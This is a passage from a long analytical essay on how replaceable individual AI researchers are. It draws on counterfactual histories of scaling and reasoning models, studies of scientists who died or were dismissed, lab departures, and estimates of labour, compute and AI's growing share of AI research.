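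But models were also growing quickly outside OpenAI. Nvidia trained one with 8.3 billion parameters in 2019, Google reached 11 billion that October, and Microsoft announced 17 billion in February 2020. GPT-3 was about ten times the size of Microsoft's model, so training it on the same amount of text would take about ten times the compute. If compute grew 4.1 times a year, others would have needed about 20 months to reach GPT-3's size, getting there in the autumn of 2021, roughly a year and a half late. AI21 Labs, a small Israeli company, actually released a slightly larger model than GPT-3 in August 2021. Latecomers would also have had cheaper chips, so once convinced that larger models were worth training, they could have made bigger jumps in size and recovered some of the lost time.

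This calculation's weakness is that it relies on a trend OpenAI had influenced. Nvidia and Microsoft built their large models after seeing GPT-2 and followed its general design, and AI21 had GPT-3 to copy. Without OpenAI, compute budgets might have grown more slowly. The dispute therefore depends heavily on why spending grew. If cheaper chips and competition would have pushed companies towards larger models anyway, the believers probably sped up the field by a year or two. If companies spent so much because OpenAI had shown them it would work, the believers could have sped it up by several years. That would be a larger effect than inventing the transformer had, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM stayed fairly small until somebody trained big models.

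Even then, a group would have produced the effect. The scaling-laws paper has ten authors and the GPT-3 paper has 31, and executives had to approve the compute. A single researcher who persuaded them might have been pivotal, but we can't tell from the published record whether a colleague would have made the same case a few months later.

### Reasoning models, 2024 to 2025

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese lab DeepSeek previewed a competitor in November, and Google followed in December. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and described how it had trained the model. Moonshot, another Chinese lab, announced its own, Kimi k1.5, the same day. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing power to train as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

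Taken at face value, these dates suggest that o1's inventors were about four months ahead. But DeepSeek and Moonshot knew that o1 existed. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning but said publicly that it used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) and that longer thinking gave better answers. Rivals therefore knew which direction was worth a large investment, which is often the most expensive thing to find out.

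A better test is how long OpenAI had the method before anyone else had seen it work. Shlegeris counts about ten months of secrecy, from November 2023, when the press reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, to the release of o1. No rival released a comparable model in that time. He has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew the technique. Without OpenAI, the discovery would probably have been delayed by more than the four months between o1 and R1. The delay might even have exceeded the fourteen months between the first reports of Q* and R1, since those reports also gave rivals a hint.

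Someone else would probably have made the same discoveries within a few years. Researchers at Stanford and Google trained a model on its own successful reasoning in 2022. In February 2024, seven months before o1 came out, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1, and it was already applying the method to mathematics. Mathematical reasoning was a well-known weakness of language models, and researchers can check the answers automatically, so many people could see both the value of improving it and a way to try.

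Training with more compute could also have achieved some of what the technique did. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth about ten times as much initial training compute. At the growth rate used above, the field would have needed about 20 months to match that gain by training larger models. By this estimate, the inventors of reasoning models could have saved at most that long on abilities that either method can produce. This limit doesn't apply to abilities that come only from learning to reason at length, if there are any.

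### How fast ideas spread

After one lab has shown that something works, others usually catch up within months. In an example Epoch AI gives from biology, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, with limited public information. In late 2026 the best models that anyone can download, most of them Chinese, are still some months behind the strongest American ones. Epoch AI describes the lag of open models as roughly constant, although Tang Jie, head of the Chinese lab Zhipu AI, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

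Such lags can make the followers look more inventive than they are. A lab can train its model on large numbers of answers from a stronger one, a practice loosely called distillation. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that this makes the follower's compute go several times as far. The follower's model may then be six months behind in ability, while its researchers are further behind in understanding how to build such a model unaided. Some followers would slow down if the leading lab stopped releasing models, so their progress is poor evidence that the leader's researchers are replaceable.

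Copying also takes time and compute. Epoch AI notes that even a lab that learns a rival's method on the day of release needs perhaps three months for a new training run, and it must first find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could simply copy other labs' results.

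Shlegeris estimated how far into the future he would have to see everything public and all the rumours to learn as much as he would from working at a frontier lab today. His answer was 2.5 months, similar to the median view of the lab employees he asked. But he was judging how useful the information is for making AI go well, and he considers new algorithms the least important part of it for that purpose. A rival company trying to build a better model might value the same secrets at much more than 2.5 months. Shlegeris is also unusually well connected, so an outsider without friends at the labs would be further behind than he is.

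One commenter on his essay had the impression that ideas flow much more freely between the labs than from the labs to the public. That fits *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues for the research institute RAND, which found that such ideas are hard to protect. A thief has to copy the whole file to steal a trained model, but some insights fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation. "Use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers" would be one such insight. The details of how to do it well, including which experiments failed, take longer to pass on.

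When discoveries spread quickly, a researcher matters less to her employer but more to the field. If rivals can copy her discovery in four months, her lab doesn't stay ahead for long. But every lab then benefits from it, so if nobody else would have made the discovery for two years, she has moved the whole field forward by nearly two years. How quickly rivals copy an idea is poor evidence of how long they would have taken to think of it.

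Labs could slow the spread of their discoveries. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up knowledge so that few employees have all of it, and they think protection against the most capable states could require isolated facilities and limits on travel and remote work. Shlegeris expects the leading lab to become more secretive if AI speeds up its research and it pulls ahead. Each lab would then have to discover more for itself, but separated groups don't always discover the same things. Clancy describes how Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. As the Cold War ended, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems.

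## What happens to research when a key person leaves or dies?

The timing of rival discoveries gives some idea of how close other people were. A more direct test of whether someone is replaceable is to see how research goes without them. This test is hard to interpret because people usually have reasons for leaving. A researcher may quit because her project is failing, in which case it would have gone badly even if she had stayed. Or she may leave once the hard part is done, and the project may then go well without her.

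Sudden deaths avoid most of this problem, because a heart attack doesn't depend on how a project is going. Economists call such a death a natural experiment, since chance determines who loses a colleague. They compare people who lost a colleague with similar people who didn't, before and after the death. If people publish less as they grow older, the decline appears in both groups, and the comparison removes it. Governments have also dismissed scientists for reasons unrelated to their research, and economists have used those dismissals in the same way.

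### Star scientists

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) applied this method to American medical research in *Superstar Extinction*. They started with 10,349 elite life scientists, about 5% of the profession, chosen for their grants, citations, patents or prizes. Of these, 248 died while still active in research. The team excluded 136 whose colleagues could have anticipated the death, then followed 5,267 medical-school scientists who had written papers with the remaining 112.

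After a star died, the collaborators' output fell by 5% to 8%, with each paper weighted by how often scientists cite the journal it appeared in. The fall took three or four years to become clear, and the collaborators showed no sign of recovering. The average star had 47 collaborators, so together they lost about as much output as two to four average collaborators produce, on top of whatever the star would have written.

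Most of the collaborators were not working on a project with the star at the time. The average pair had written fewer than three papers together, the last about nine years earlier. Collaborators who worked on the most similar topics lost the most, while the star's influence over grants made no clear difference. The team concluded that losing the star's ideas hurt collaborators more than losing the star's patronage.

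But other people may take up work that a star's collaborators drop. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 elite life scientists who died while still active, some suddenly and some after long illnesses. It used the medical database PubMed to find the papers closest in subject to each one that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. This produced 3,076 small subfields, averaging about 76 papers each at the time of the death, which the study compared with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars had lived.

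After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the subfield's total rose by about 5%, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Most of the growth came from people new to the subfield, who drew on different earlier work. Many of the extra papers were influential. The number that ended up among the most-cited 1% rose by 38%, while the number in the bottom half hardly changed. The team thinks the growth happened because outsiders hesitate to challenge a dominant scientist who is still alive.

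These totals leave out the star's own papers, so they don't account for what the star would have written. The newcomers also wrote these papers instead of papers in other subfields, so they didn't publish more overall. And paper counts don't measure when a particular discovery arrived. If a star was two years from a cure, and the newcomers did equally well-cited work on something else, the cure would be late even though the subfield looked healthy.

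### Ordinary inventors

Most people in industrial research are not stars. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-specific capital and innovation*, matched American patents to tax records and studied 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger and had applied for an average of 2.5 patents. They compared 14,150 people who had shared a patent with one of these inventors to 13,350 people who had shared a patent with a similar inventor who lived. Eight years after the death, the co-inventors were earning 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by citations from later patents, were down 15%.

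Much of that 15% consists of patents that the surviving inventor would have made with the one who died. When Jaravel and colleagues counted only patents made without the dead inventor, the drop was much smaller. Losing a better-paid partner did more harm than losing a worse-paid one, which suggests that some inventors are harder to replace than others. But the harm didn't spread beyond people who had worked with the dead inventor. Colleagues at the same firm who had never shared a patent with the deceased applied for about 2.5% more patents afterwards, perhaps because the death opened up promotions and resources. People who had shared patents with the surviving co-inventors, but not with the deceased, showed no clear change.

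The losses were smaller in Germany. *Filling the Gap* (Poege, Gaessler and colleagues, 2022) identified 845 inventors who died unexpectedly at 60 or younger. Over the next five years, their co-inventors applied for about 2% fewer patents, a third of the American effect over the same period. Co-inventors who worked for other employers applied for about 5% fewer, while those who worked for the same employer as the dead inventor had no detectable drop.

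Co-inventors at the same employer were also less likely to leave in the six months after the death and more likely to be promoted within a year, mainly when the inventor who died had been senior. Poege and colleagues think that employers needed to keep their projects going and so gave the remaining inventors more resources and better conditions, though they could not observe this bargaining directly. The promotions are what we would expect if a company fills most gaps from within, and a frontier lab that loses a research leader would presumably try to do the same.

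### Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically suspect scientists from German universities. Some departments lost more than half their members and others none. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared the effects of these dismissals and of wartime bombing, which wrecked some departments' buildings and spared others. Losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output ordinarily varies), and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital reduced output by a quarter as much, and the department recovered.

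When scientists left a department, much of what it lost was probably just their own work. Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Those who stayed did not become less productive when they lost good colleagues in their own department, but losing a co-author reduced their productivity by roughly an eighth in physics and a sixth in chemistry.

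Many of the dismissed scientists carried on working abroad. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the fields of the chemists who came to the United States, mainly because the émigrés attracted new people to those fields. Part of Germany's loss was therefore a gain for the United States, just as an AI lab gains when a researcher leaves another lab to join it.

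### How well the findings carry over to AI labs

In these studies, people who had worked closely with the lost researcher usually produced less for years afterwards, but the wider field or firm often did not. These findings may not apply directly to frontier labs, which differ from university biology in ways that could make a researcher either more or less replaceable.

When a researcher leaves a frontier lab, the compute stays, and somebody else gets to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she directed a tenth of the lab's experiments, and that her successor learns 80% as much from each one. The lab then loses only 2% of its insights, even if nobody in the world is quite as good as she was. (If she directed all the experiments, it would lose 20%.)

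However, the biologists' subfields held up because outsiders arrived with new ideas. Someone outside a frontier lab can't easily do that if testing an idea takes millions of dollars' worth of compute. Azoulay and colleagues expect that where research needs expensive, specialised equipment, the rules for using it will favour insiders. They looked separately at subfields that rely heavily on clinical trials, which also need a lot of infrastructure, and found effects of similar size, but these subfields were only a tenth of the sample and the estimates were imprecise. Waldinger noted on a London School of Economics blog that science now relies much more on costly equipment, so it isn't clear how far the historical German findings apply today.

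Secrecy also makes insiders better placed than outsiders to continue a researcher's work. A biologist's main results are usually in journals, where a stranger can use them, but only an AI lab's own staff know which of its large experiments failed. If several colleagues share that knowledge, one of them can take over. If only one person understands why a training run works, the lab may have to repeat expensive experiments, and rivals can't help because they never saw the results.

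AI research also runs on a different time scale from biology. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang suggested that the decline among collaborators took years to appear partly because they were still using the star's last ideas. AI researchers may use up a colleague's ideas faster than biologists do, so a loss might hurt sooner. It might also matter for less time, since the methods the lost person knew best could soon be out of date. We can't tell from any of the studies which effect is larger.

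Even if the numbers from the studies of deaths applied to AI, they would be most relevant to a researcher who left the field altogether, but nearly all the best-known departures from frontier labs are to other AI companies.

### What AI labs did after people left

At the end of 2020, a group of OpenAI researchers left to found Anthropic, including Dario Amodei, the vice-president of research, and Tom Brown, the GPT-3 paper's first author. GPT-3 had come out 15 months after GPT-2, but OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-4, came out 34 months after GPT-3, in March 2023.

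The departures may not have slowed OpenAI down. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. If compute grows 4.1 times a year, as in the earlier calculations, a seventyfold increase takes three years, so GPT-4 arrived about on schedule. OpenAI had been far ahead of the trend while Amodei's group was there and only kept up with it afterwards. But GPT-3 cost only a few million dollars to train, and another jump of the same proportions would have been far more expensive, whoever was in charge.

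Anthropic released its first Claude model on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4, and a year later Claude 3 Opus beat the original GPT-4 on many standard tests. The departures that led to Anthropic may have hurt OpenAI, but they gave the field another frontier lab, and the extra competition may well have sped up AI development.

*Is OpenAI OK?*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, gives a reason to distrust such comparisons. Written after Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, left in May 2024, it argues that OpenAI beat richer rivals in 2020 because its people had research taste, and that most of those people had since gone. Such a lab could look successful for years by making larger versions of what already worked, then miss the next important idea. A model released soon after a departure is therefore weak evidence about whether the lab has lost its research taste.

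The essay is opinion rather than data, and OpenAI soon produced another important idea, releasing its reasoning model o1 four months after Sutskever left. But OpenAI's credits for o1 list Sutskever as a foundational contributor, so the release doesn't show that OpenAI could have managed without him. Better evidence is that OpenAI was still ahead of Google when Kahn compared the labs in June 2026, more than five years after the Anthropic group left and two years after Sutskever did. If the departures had ruined OpenAI's judgment, we would probably have seen some sign by then.

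Meta's hiring in 2025 is an example of researchers joining a company rather than leaving one. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers that April, and in the summer it hired dozens of researchers for its superintelligence team. The team's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Meta said that its new methods could match one of the Llama 4 models with less than a tenth of the compute. The 22,000-fold efficiency gain estimated for 2012 to 2023 averages about 2.5-fold a year, so a tenfold gain in one year would equal about two and a half years of progress at that rate.

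Much of that improvement was probably catching up. Rival labs already had better methods than Llama 4's, and many of the recruits came from those labs. Meta was also increasing its capital spending, from about $72 billion in 2025 to a planned $115 billion or more in 2026. Some of the recruits can't have contributed much, since Axios reports that several left quickly, some for OpenAI. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new people, let alone from any one of them.

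Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, lost four co-founders within about a year. One of them, Barret Zoph, left in January 2026, returned to OpenAI, and left again in June. Another, Lilian Weng, said she wanted a more focused role, and days later The Information reported that she was also returning to OpenAI. Losing that many founders must have disrupted the company, but there is no earlier pace to compare with what it did next. It was less than a year old when Zoph left and had no series of frontier models of its own. Its main product until then was Tinker, a service that lets customers adapt existing models.

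Noam Shazeer's career seems to offer a better test, because he left Google twice. He left in 2021 to start Character.AI, returned in 2024, and left for OpenAI in June 2026. While he was away, ChatGPT took Google by surprise, and its first response, Bard, was weaker. Seven months after he returned, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which topped a popular ranking based on users' votes. These dates alone don't show that Shazeer determined whether Google led, though someone might read them that way.

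The timing of Google's recovery fits other explanations just as well. Google merged its two main AI groups in April 2023, more than a year before Shazeer returned. It had already begun to recover by February 2024, when it announced Gemini 1.5, which could process far longer texts than rival models. Google was trailing again by June 2026, while Shazeer was still a co-lead of Gemini. He may have helped a great deal, but Google could improve without him, and his presence wasn't enough to keep it ahead.

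Events since June 2026 add little evidence about what happens when a key person leaves. Google's next flagship model was late by August, but it had been due in June, so it must have been nearly finished, or already behind, when Shazeer left in the middle of that month. Chang (2026) reports in *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* that he went to OpenAI to work on new methods for building models, and such research can take a long time to reach a product. Sam Altman expected a lot from him, and said he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began, according to Haranas (2026) in *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*.

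John Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). DeepMind had published the code for AlphaFold 2 in 2021, so Anthropic did not need Jumper to use it. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* lists what researchers like him bring besides papers and code: a sense of which projects are promising, practice at running experiments on a huge scale, and success in persuading other scientists to join them. It adds that one major departure can lead to others. If three colleagues follow a researcher out of a lab, her counterfactual impact includes the effect of losing them, even if her own work was easy to replace.

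To isolate one person's effect, we would need many sudden departures, each matched with a similar lab that had lost nobody. Jaravel and colleagues had thousands of deaths to average over, but there are only a handful of frontier labs. These labs all hire from one another, and each releases a major new model perhaps once or twice a year. Release dates slip by months for many reasons, so if losing a researcher delayed a lab by one month, nobody could tell from the dates.

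### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and German refugee, helped two countries build the atomic bomb. He joined the British bomb project in 1941 and soon began passing information to the Soviet Union. In 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb. In June 1945, a month before the first test, he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of it.

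David Holloway (1994), in *Stalin and the Bomb*, estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. On that estimate, spying saved two or three years at most, and Fuchs's share is usually put at one to two years. A US congressional committee concluded in 1951 that Fuchs and three other spies had saved the Soviet programme at least 18 months. Soviet physicists could plainly design a bomb themselves, since in 1951 they tested one of their own design that was lighter and more powerful than their copy of the American bomb.

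Fuchs sped up the Soviet bomb mostly by passing on knowledge that other people had produced, and he did not change when the United States got its own. He was also partly replaceable as a spy. Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, independently gave the Soviet Union information about the same bomb design. Hall knew less, but Soviet scientists would have had some of the design without Fuchs. A researcher who takes a leading lab's methods to a rival could similarly save the rival a year without making the most advanced AI arrive any sooner.

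Even the estimate of one to two years depends on what else was holding up the Soviet programme. It was very short of uranium, which it needed to make plutonium. In 1945 a Soviet team found more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany, and Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, later said that this had saved about a year. The two savings don't simply add up, because the Soviet Union needed both a design and enough plutonium before it could test a bomb. If the plutonium would not have been ready until 1949 anyway, the design that arrived in 1945 saved only the time the Soviet Union would have spent after that waiting for its physicists to finish their own.

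## How much could departures delay advanced AI, now that AI does part of the research?

Release dates are too noisy to reveal a delay of a few weeks, but we can work out roughly how long a delay to expect. Suppose a researcher leaves AI altogether instead of moving to a rival. A simple estimate of how much later advanced AI arrives is:

delay ≈ person's share of research labour × labour's share of progress × fraction not replaced × time remaining

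The first two terms give the percentage by which progress would slow if nobody took over her work. The third adjusts for the people who do take it over. Multiplying by the time remaining gives the delay. For example, if progress is 1% slower and 100 weeks remain, the delay is about a week.

### One star, and a hundred

Take a field of 5,000 researchers and a star who does 30 times as much as the average one. Her share of the labour is about 30 in 5,000, or 0.6%. Assume that labour is worth half of progress, so that 1% less labour makes progress half a percent slower. Assume also that other people make up for 70% of what she would have done, and that advanced AI would have arrived in five years. Then the delay is

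0.006 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 5 years = 0.0045 years, or about 1.6 days.

Now take 100 people who together supply 20% of the labour, which means that each does about 12 times as much as each of the other 4,900. Replacing them all at once would be harder than replacing one star, because some of them would have been each other's successors. If the field replaces only half of their work, the delay is

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 years = 0.25 years, or three months.

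Every input here is an assumption. The figure of 30 is the pay gap between a star and an ordinary colleague at the same lab, so it probably overstates the gap in output. The 5,000 is a round number, and nobody has measured how much of a departed researcher's work others replace. The table changes one assumption about the star at a time and holds the rest fixed.

| Assumption | Value used | Lower value | Higher value |
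|---|---|---|---|
| Star's output compared with the average | 30 times | 3.7 times: 0.2 days | 300 times: 15.5 days |
| Labour's share of progress | 50% | 10%: 0.3 days | 90%: 3 days |
| Fraction replaced | 70% | none: 5.5 days | 95%: 0.3 days |
| Time remaining | 5 years | 1 year: 0.3 days | 10 years: 3.3 days |

The star's output and the fraction replaced affect the estimate most, because we know least about them. (The 3.7 is the AI Futures Model's figure for the research taste of someone at the 99.9th percentile.) Depending on the values chosen for all four inputs, the star's exit delays the field by anywhere from about two minutes to six months. To cause a three-month delay by herself under the original assumptions, she would have to do a third of the field's research, the same amount as 2,500 average colleagues.

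The formula treats research as a steady flow of work, so it handles rare discoveries badly. Suppose the star has a 1% chance of finding something in the next five years that nobody else would find for another year. That chance alone gives an expected delay of 3.7 days if the star leaves, more than twice the formula's estimate. Most such stars would make almost no difference, but one in a hundred would move the field forward by a year. People who cite the transformer or the early believers in scaling as evidence that individuals matter are choosing these rare cases, usually after the fact.

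For the larger group, the formula probably overstates the delay, because it assumes that a loss slows the field by the same percentage every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a rough calibration in which research effort and algorithmic efficiency each grow about threefold a year. If efficiency grows at a constant rate while effort triples every year, ideas must be getting harder to find. A field that had lost some of its researchers would then be working on slightly easier problems than it otherwise would, and would partly catch up. In the example, the 100 departures cut research effort by 5%, which in the long run would leave algorithms about 5% less efficient than they would have been. At threefold growth a year, that is 17 days of progress. The same departures could therefore delay the field by three months or by two and a half weeks, depending on how quickly the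 remaining ideas get harder.

### Labour against compute

We can test the assumption that labour accounts for half of progress in two ways. One is to look at what labs spend. If a lab divides its budget sensibly, the last dollar it spends on salaries buys as much progress as the last dollar it spends on chips. We can then use labour's share of research spending to work out how much research would fall if the lab had 1% less labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If we use a third instead of a half, the star's delay falls to 1.1 days and the group's to two months.

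Even a third may overstate labour's share of progress, because models also improve when labs train them with more compute, which needs no new ideas. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they account for about 40% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale, and labour's share is a third of that, or about 13%. The 100 departures would then delay advanced AI by less than a month. A more recent estimate is that algorithms improve tenfold a year, which would raise labour's share to about 20%.

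*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 paper on automated research, includes another reason to lower the figure. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work, so losing some of them slows progress by less than their share of the research.

The other way is to ask how well labour and compute substitute for each other. If researchers with fewer chips can get the same results by thinking harder about each experiment, the two are substitutes. If every idea needs a large experiment whoever thought of it, they are complements. Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity production function:

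F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is effective research effort, K is research compute, L is labour, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of compute. In words, research effort is a kind of average of compute and labour, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, determines how far plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. Above 1 they are substitutes and below 1 they are complements. At 0 the lab needs them in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and extra units of one are useless without the other. (At exactly 1 the formula takes a different form, K^γ × L^(1 − γ), and labour's share of progress is the same however much of each there is.)

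Suppose a lab starts with one unit each of labour and compute, weighted equally. If σ is 2.58, halving its labour cuts research effort by 27%, and doubling its labour raises research effort by 47%. If σ is 0.1, halving its labour cuts research effort by 46%, but doubling it adds only 8%. So a lab that would gain little from more researchers might still lose a lot if half of them left.

Whatever the value of σ, the lab in this example loses about half a percent of its research effort when it loses 1% of its labour. But when σ is low, that loss depends heavily on the balance between labour and compute. If σ is 0.1 and the lab has 50% more labour, labour's share of progress is only 2.5%, and the star's exit delays the field by about two hours. If the lab instead has a third less labour than in the example, the share is 97%, and her exit delays the field by three days. People who say "compute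 is the bottleneck" are claiming that labs are in the first situation.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 observations that each covered one lab in one year between 2014 and 2024. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising lab should increase its compute per worker by σ percent. Over that decade, compute became far cheaper relative to labour, and labs bought far more of it per worker. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

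But frontier models were also growing, so a given amount of compute allowed fewer experiments at the frontier's scale. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run. These experiments became more expensive relative to labour, yet labs spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that labour was a poor substitute. The estimate of σ in this version was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ near zero would make labour and experiments close to perfect complements.

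Neither result is solid. The headcounts include people who don't do research, and some of the wages come from job postings. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every lab used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor throughout, the error wouldn't matter, but if the ratio changed over the decade, Whitfill and Wu say their second estimate could be badly wrong. Their first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just on the side of complements, when they calculated compute prices differently. They later helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls the findings inconclusive.

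People who have worked at the labs tend to think compute limits progress more than labour does. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that each thought 30 times as fast as a human, which is 900 times as much labour. Most said the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

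They still guessed that 900 times the labour would make overall progress 2 to 20 times as fast. Extra labour could catch subtle bugs, stop failing experiments early, and test more ideas at a small scale, although some methods work only at a large scale. If they are right, labour's share of progress averages between 10% and 44% as labour increases 900-fold. Forethought cautions that five people from its own professional networks are a small and biased sample.

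More recent guesses fall in the same range. In 2026 Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed that labour would have to become about 5 times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. It put the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model at about 8 times, and interpreted Anthropic as implying about 40. These correspond to labour shares of 43%, 33% and 19%, all below the original estimate of 50%. But they apply to a lab gaining labour, and if labour and compute are complements, losing labour slows progress more than gaining it speeds progress up.

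A lab staffed by weaker researchers would fall behind however many chips it had, and Meta's trouble with Llama 4 suggests that money for chips is not enough. In the example above, making every researcher in the lab half as productive would reduce its research effort by 27% to 46%. But if someone half as good replaces just one researcher in a lab of 1,000, the lab loses 0.05% of its labour and, in the same example, about 0.025% of its research effort.

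The reply is stronger when it concerns who chooses the experiments. The production function measures labour by headcount, but someone with better research taste learns more from the same chips. The invented researcher directs a tenth of her lab's experiments, and her successor learns 80% as much from each, so the lab loses 2% of its insights. If it is one of five equal labs, the field loses 0.4%, which over five years is a delay of about a week if progress depends entirely on such insights. That is still short, but it is more than four times the star's 1.6 days, and it assumes a fairly good successor.

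### How much of the research AI does

Both labour shares and the interviews date from when people did nearly all the research. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure had been below 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating. People still supervised the work, so "led" doesn't mean that Claude could have done it alone. Anthropic published the figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* as one of three measures that would let the public follow what happens inside labs.

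The next month, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gave a more modest account, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (here, AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may describe slightly different periods, and a company also has some reason to play down acceleration in a safety report and play it up in an interview.

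The best outside evidence is from METR, the evaluation group behind RE-Bench, which examined internal data and interviewed staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outside readers can't check how strong the case is.

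Other measurements also suggest that AI is speeding up research, but they differ more on how much. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of software tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs, was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. In August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic had also reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From that figure, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated in July that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, if the new code was as good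 and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

If AI makes every researcher twice as productive, the star's share of research labour doesn't change, because her colleagues have sped up too. But if the whole field moves twice as fast, five years of progress would take two and a half, and her exit would delay it by 0.8 days instead of 1.6. If AI instead works alongside people as extra labour and does 26% of the total, every human share shrinks by about a quarter, and the delay falls from 1.6 days to 1.2. Both adjustments matter much less than our uncertainty about how much of her work others would take over.

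The bigger question is whether research could keep accelerating as people left. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress gets faster with no growth in staff or compute. For this to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. The paper estimates the actual figure at about 9%, by spreading the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 over the 16 points Claude had gained since February 2025. It describes the fourfold figure as very likely an overestimate. By this calculation, AI research in mid-2026 still needed growing numbers of people or chips to keep accelerating, although the return was rising.

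### The apple-picking model

AI could do a large share of research and still leave the field dependent on people. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. An AI agent is a robot that picks quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower apples. Humans are slower and can reach them all. The number left on the tree, as a fraction of the total, is

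apples left = λe^(−H − A) + (1 − λ)e^(−H)

λ is the fraction of apples within the agents' reach. H is the money spent on human picking multiplied by the rate at which humans find apples, and A is the same for agents. The first part of the formula covers the low apples, which both humans and agents can pick. The second covers the high apples, which only humans can pick, so A doesn't appear there.

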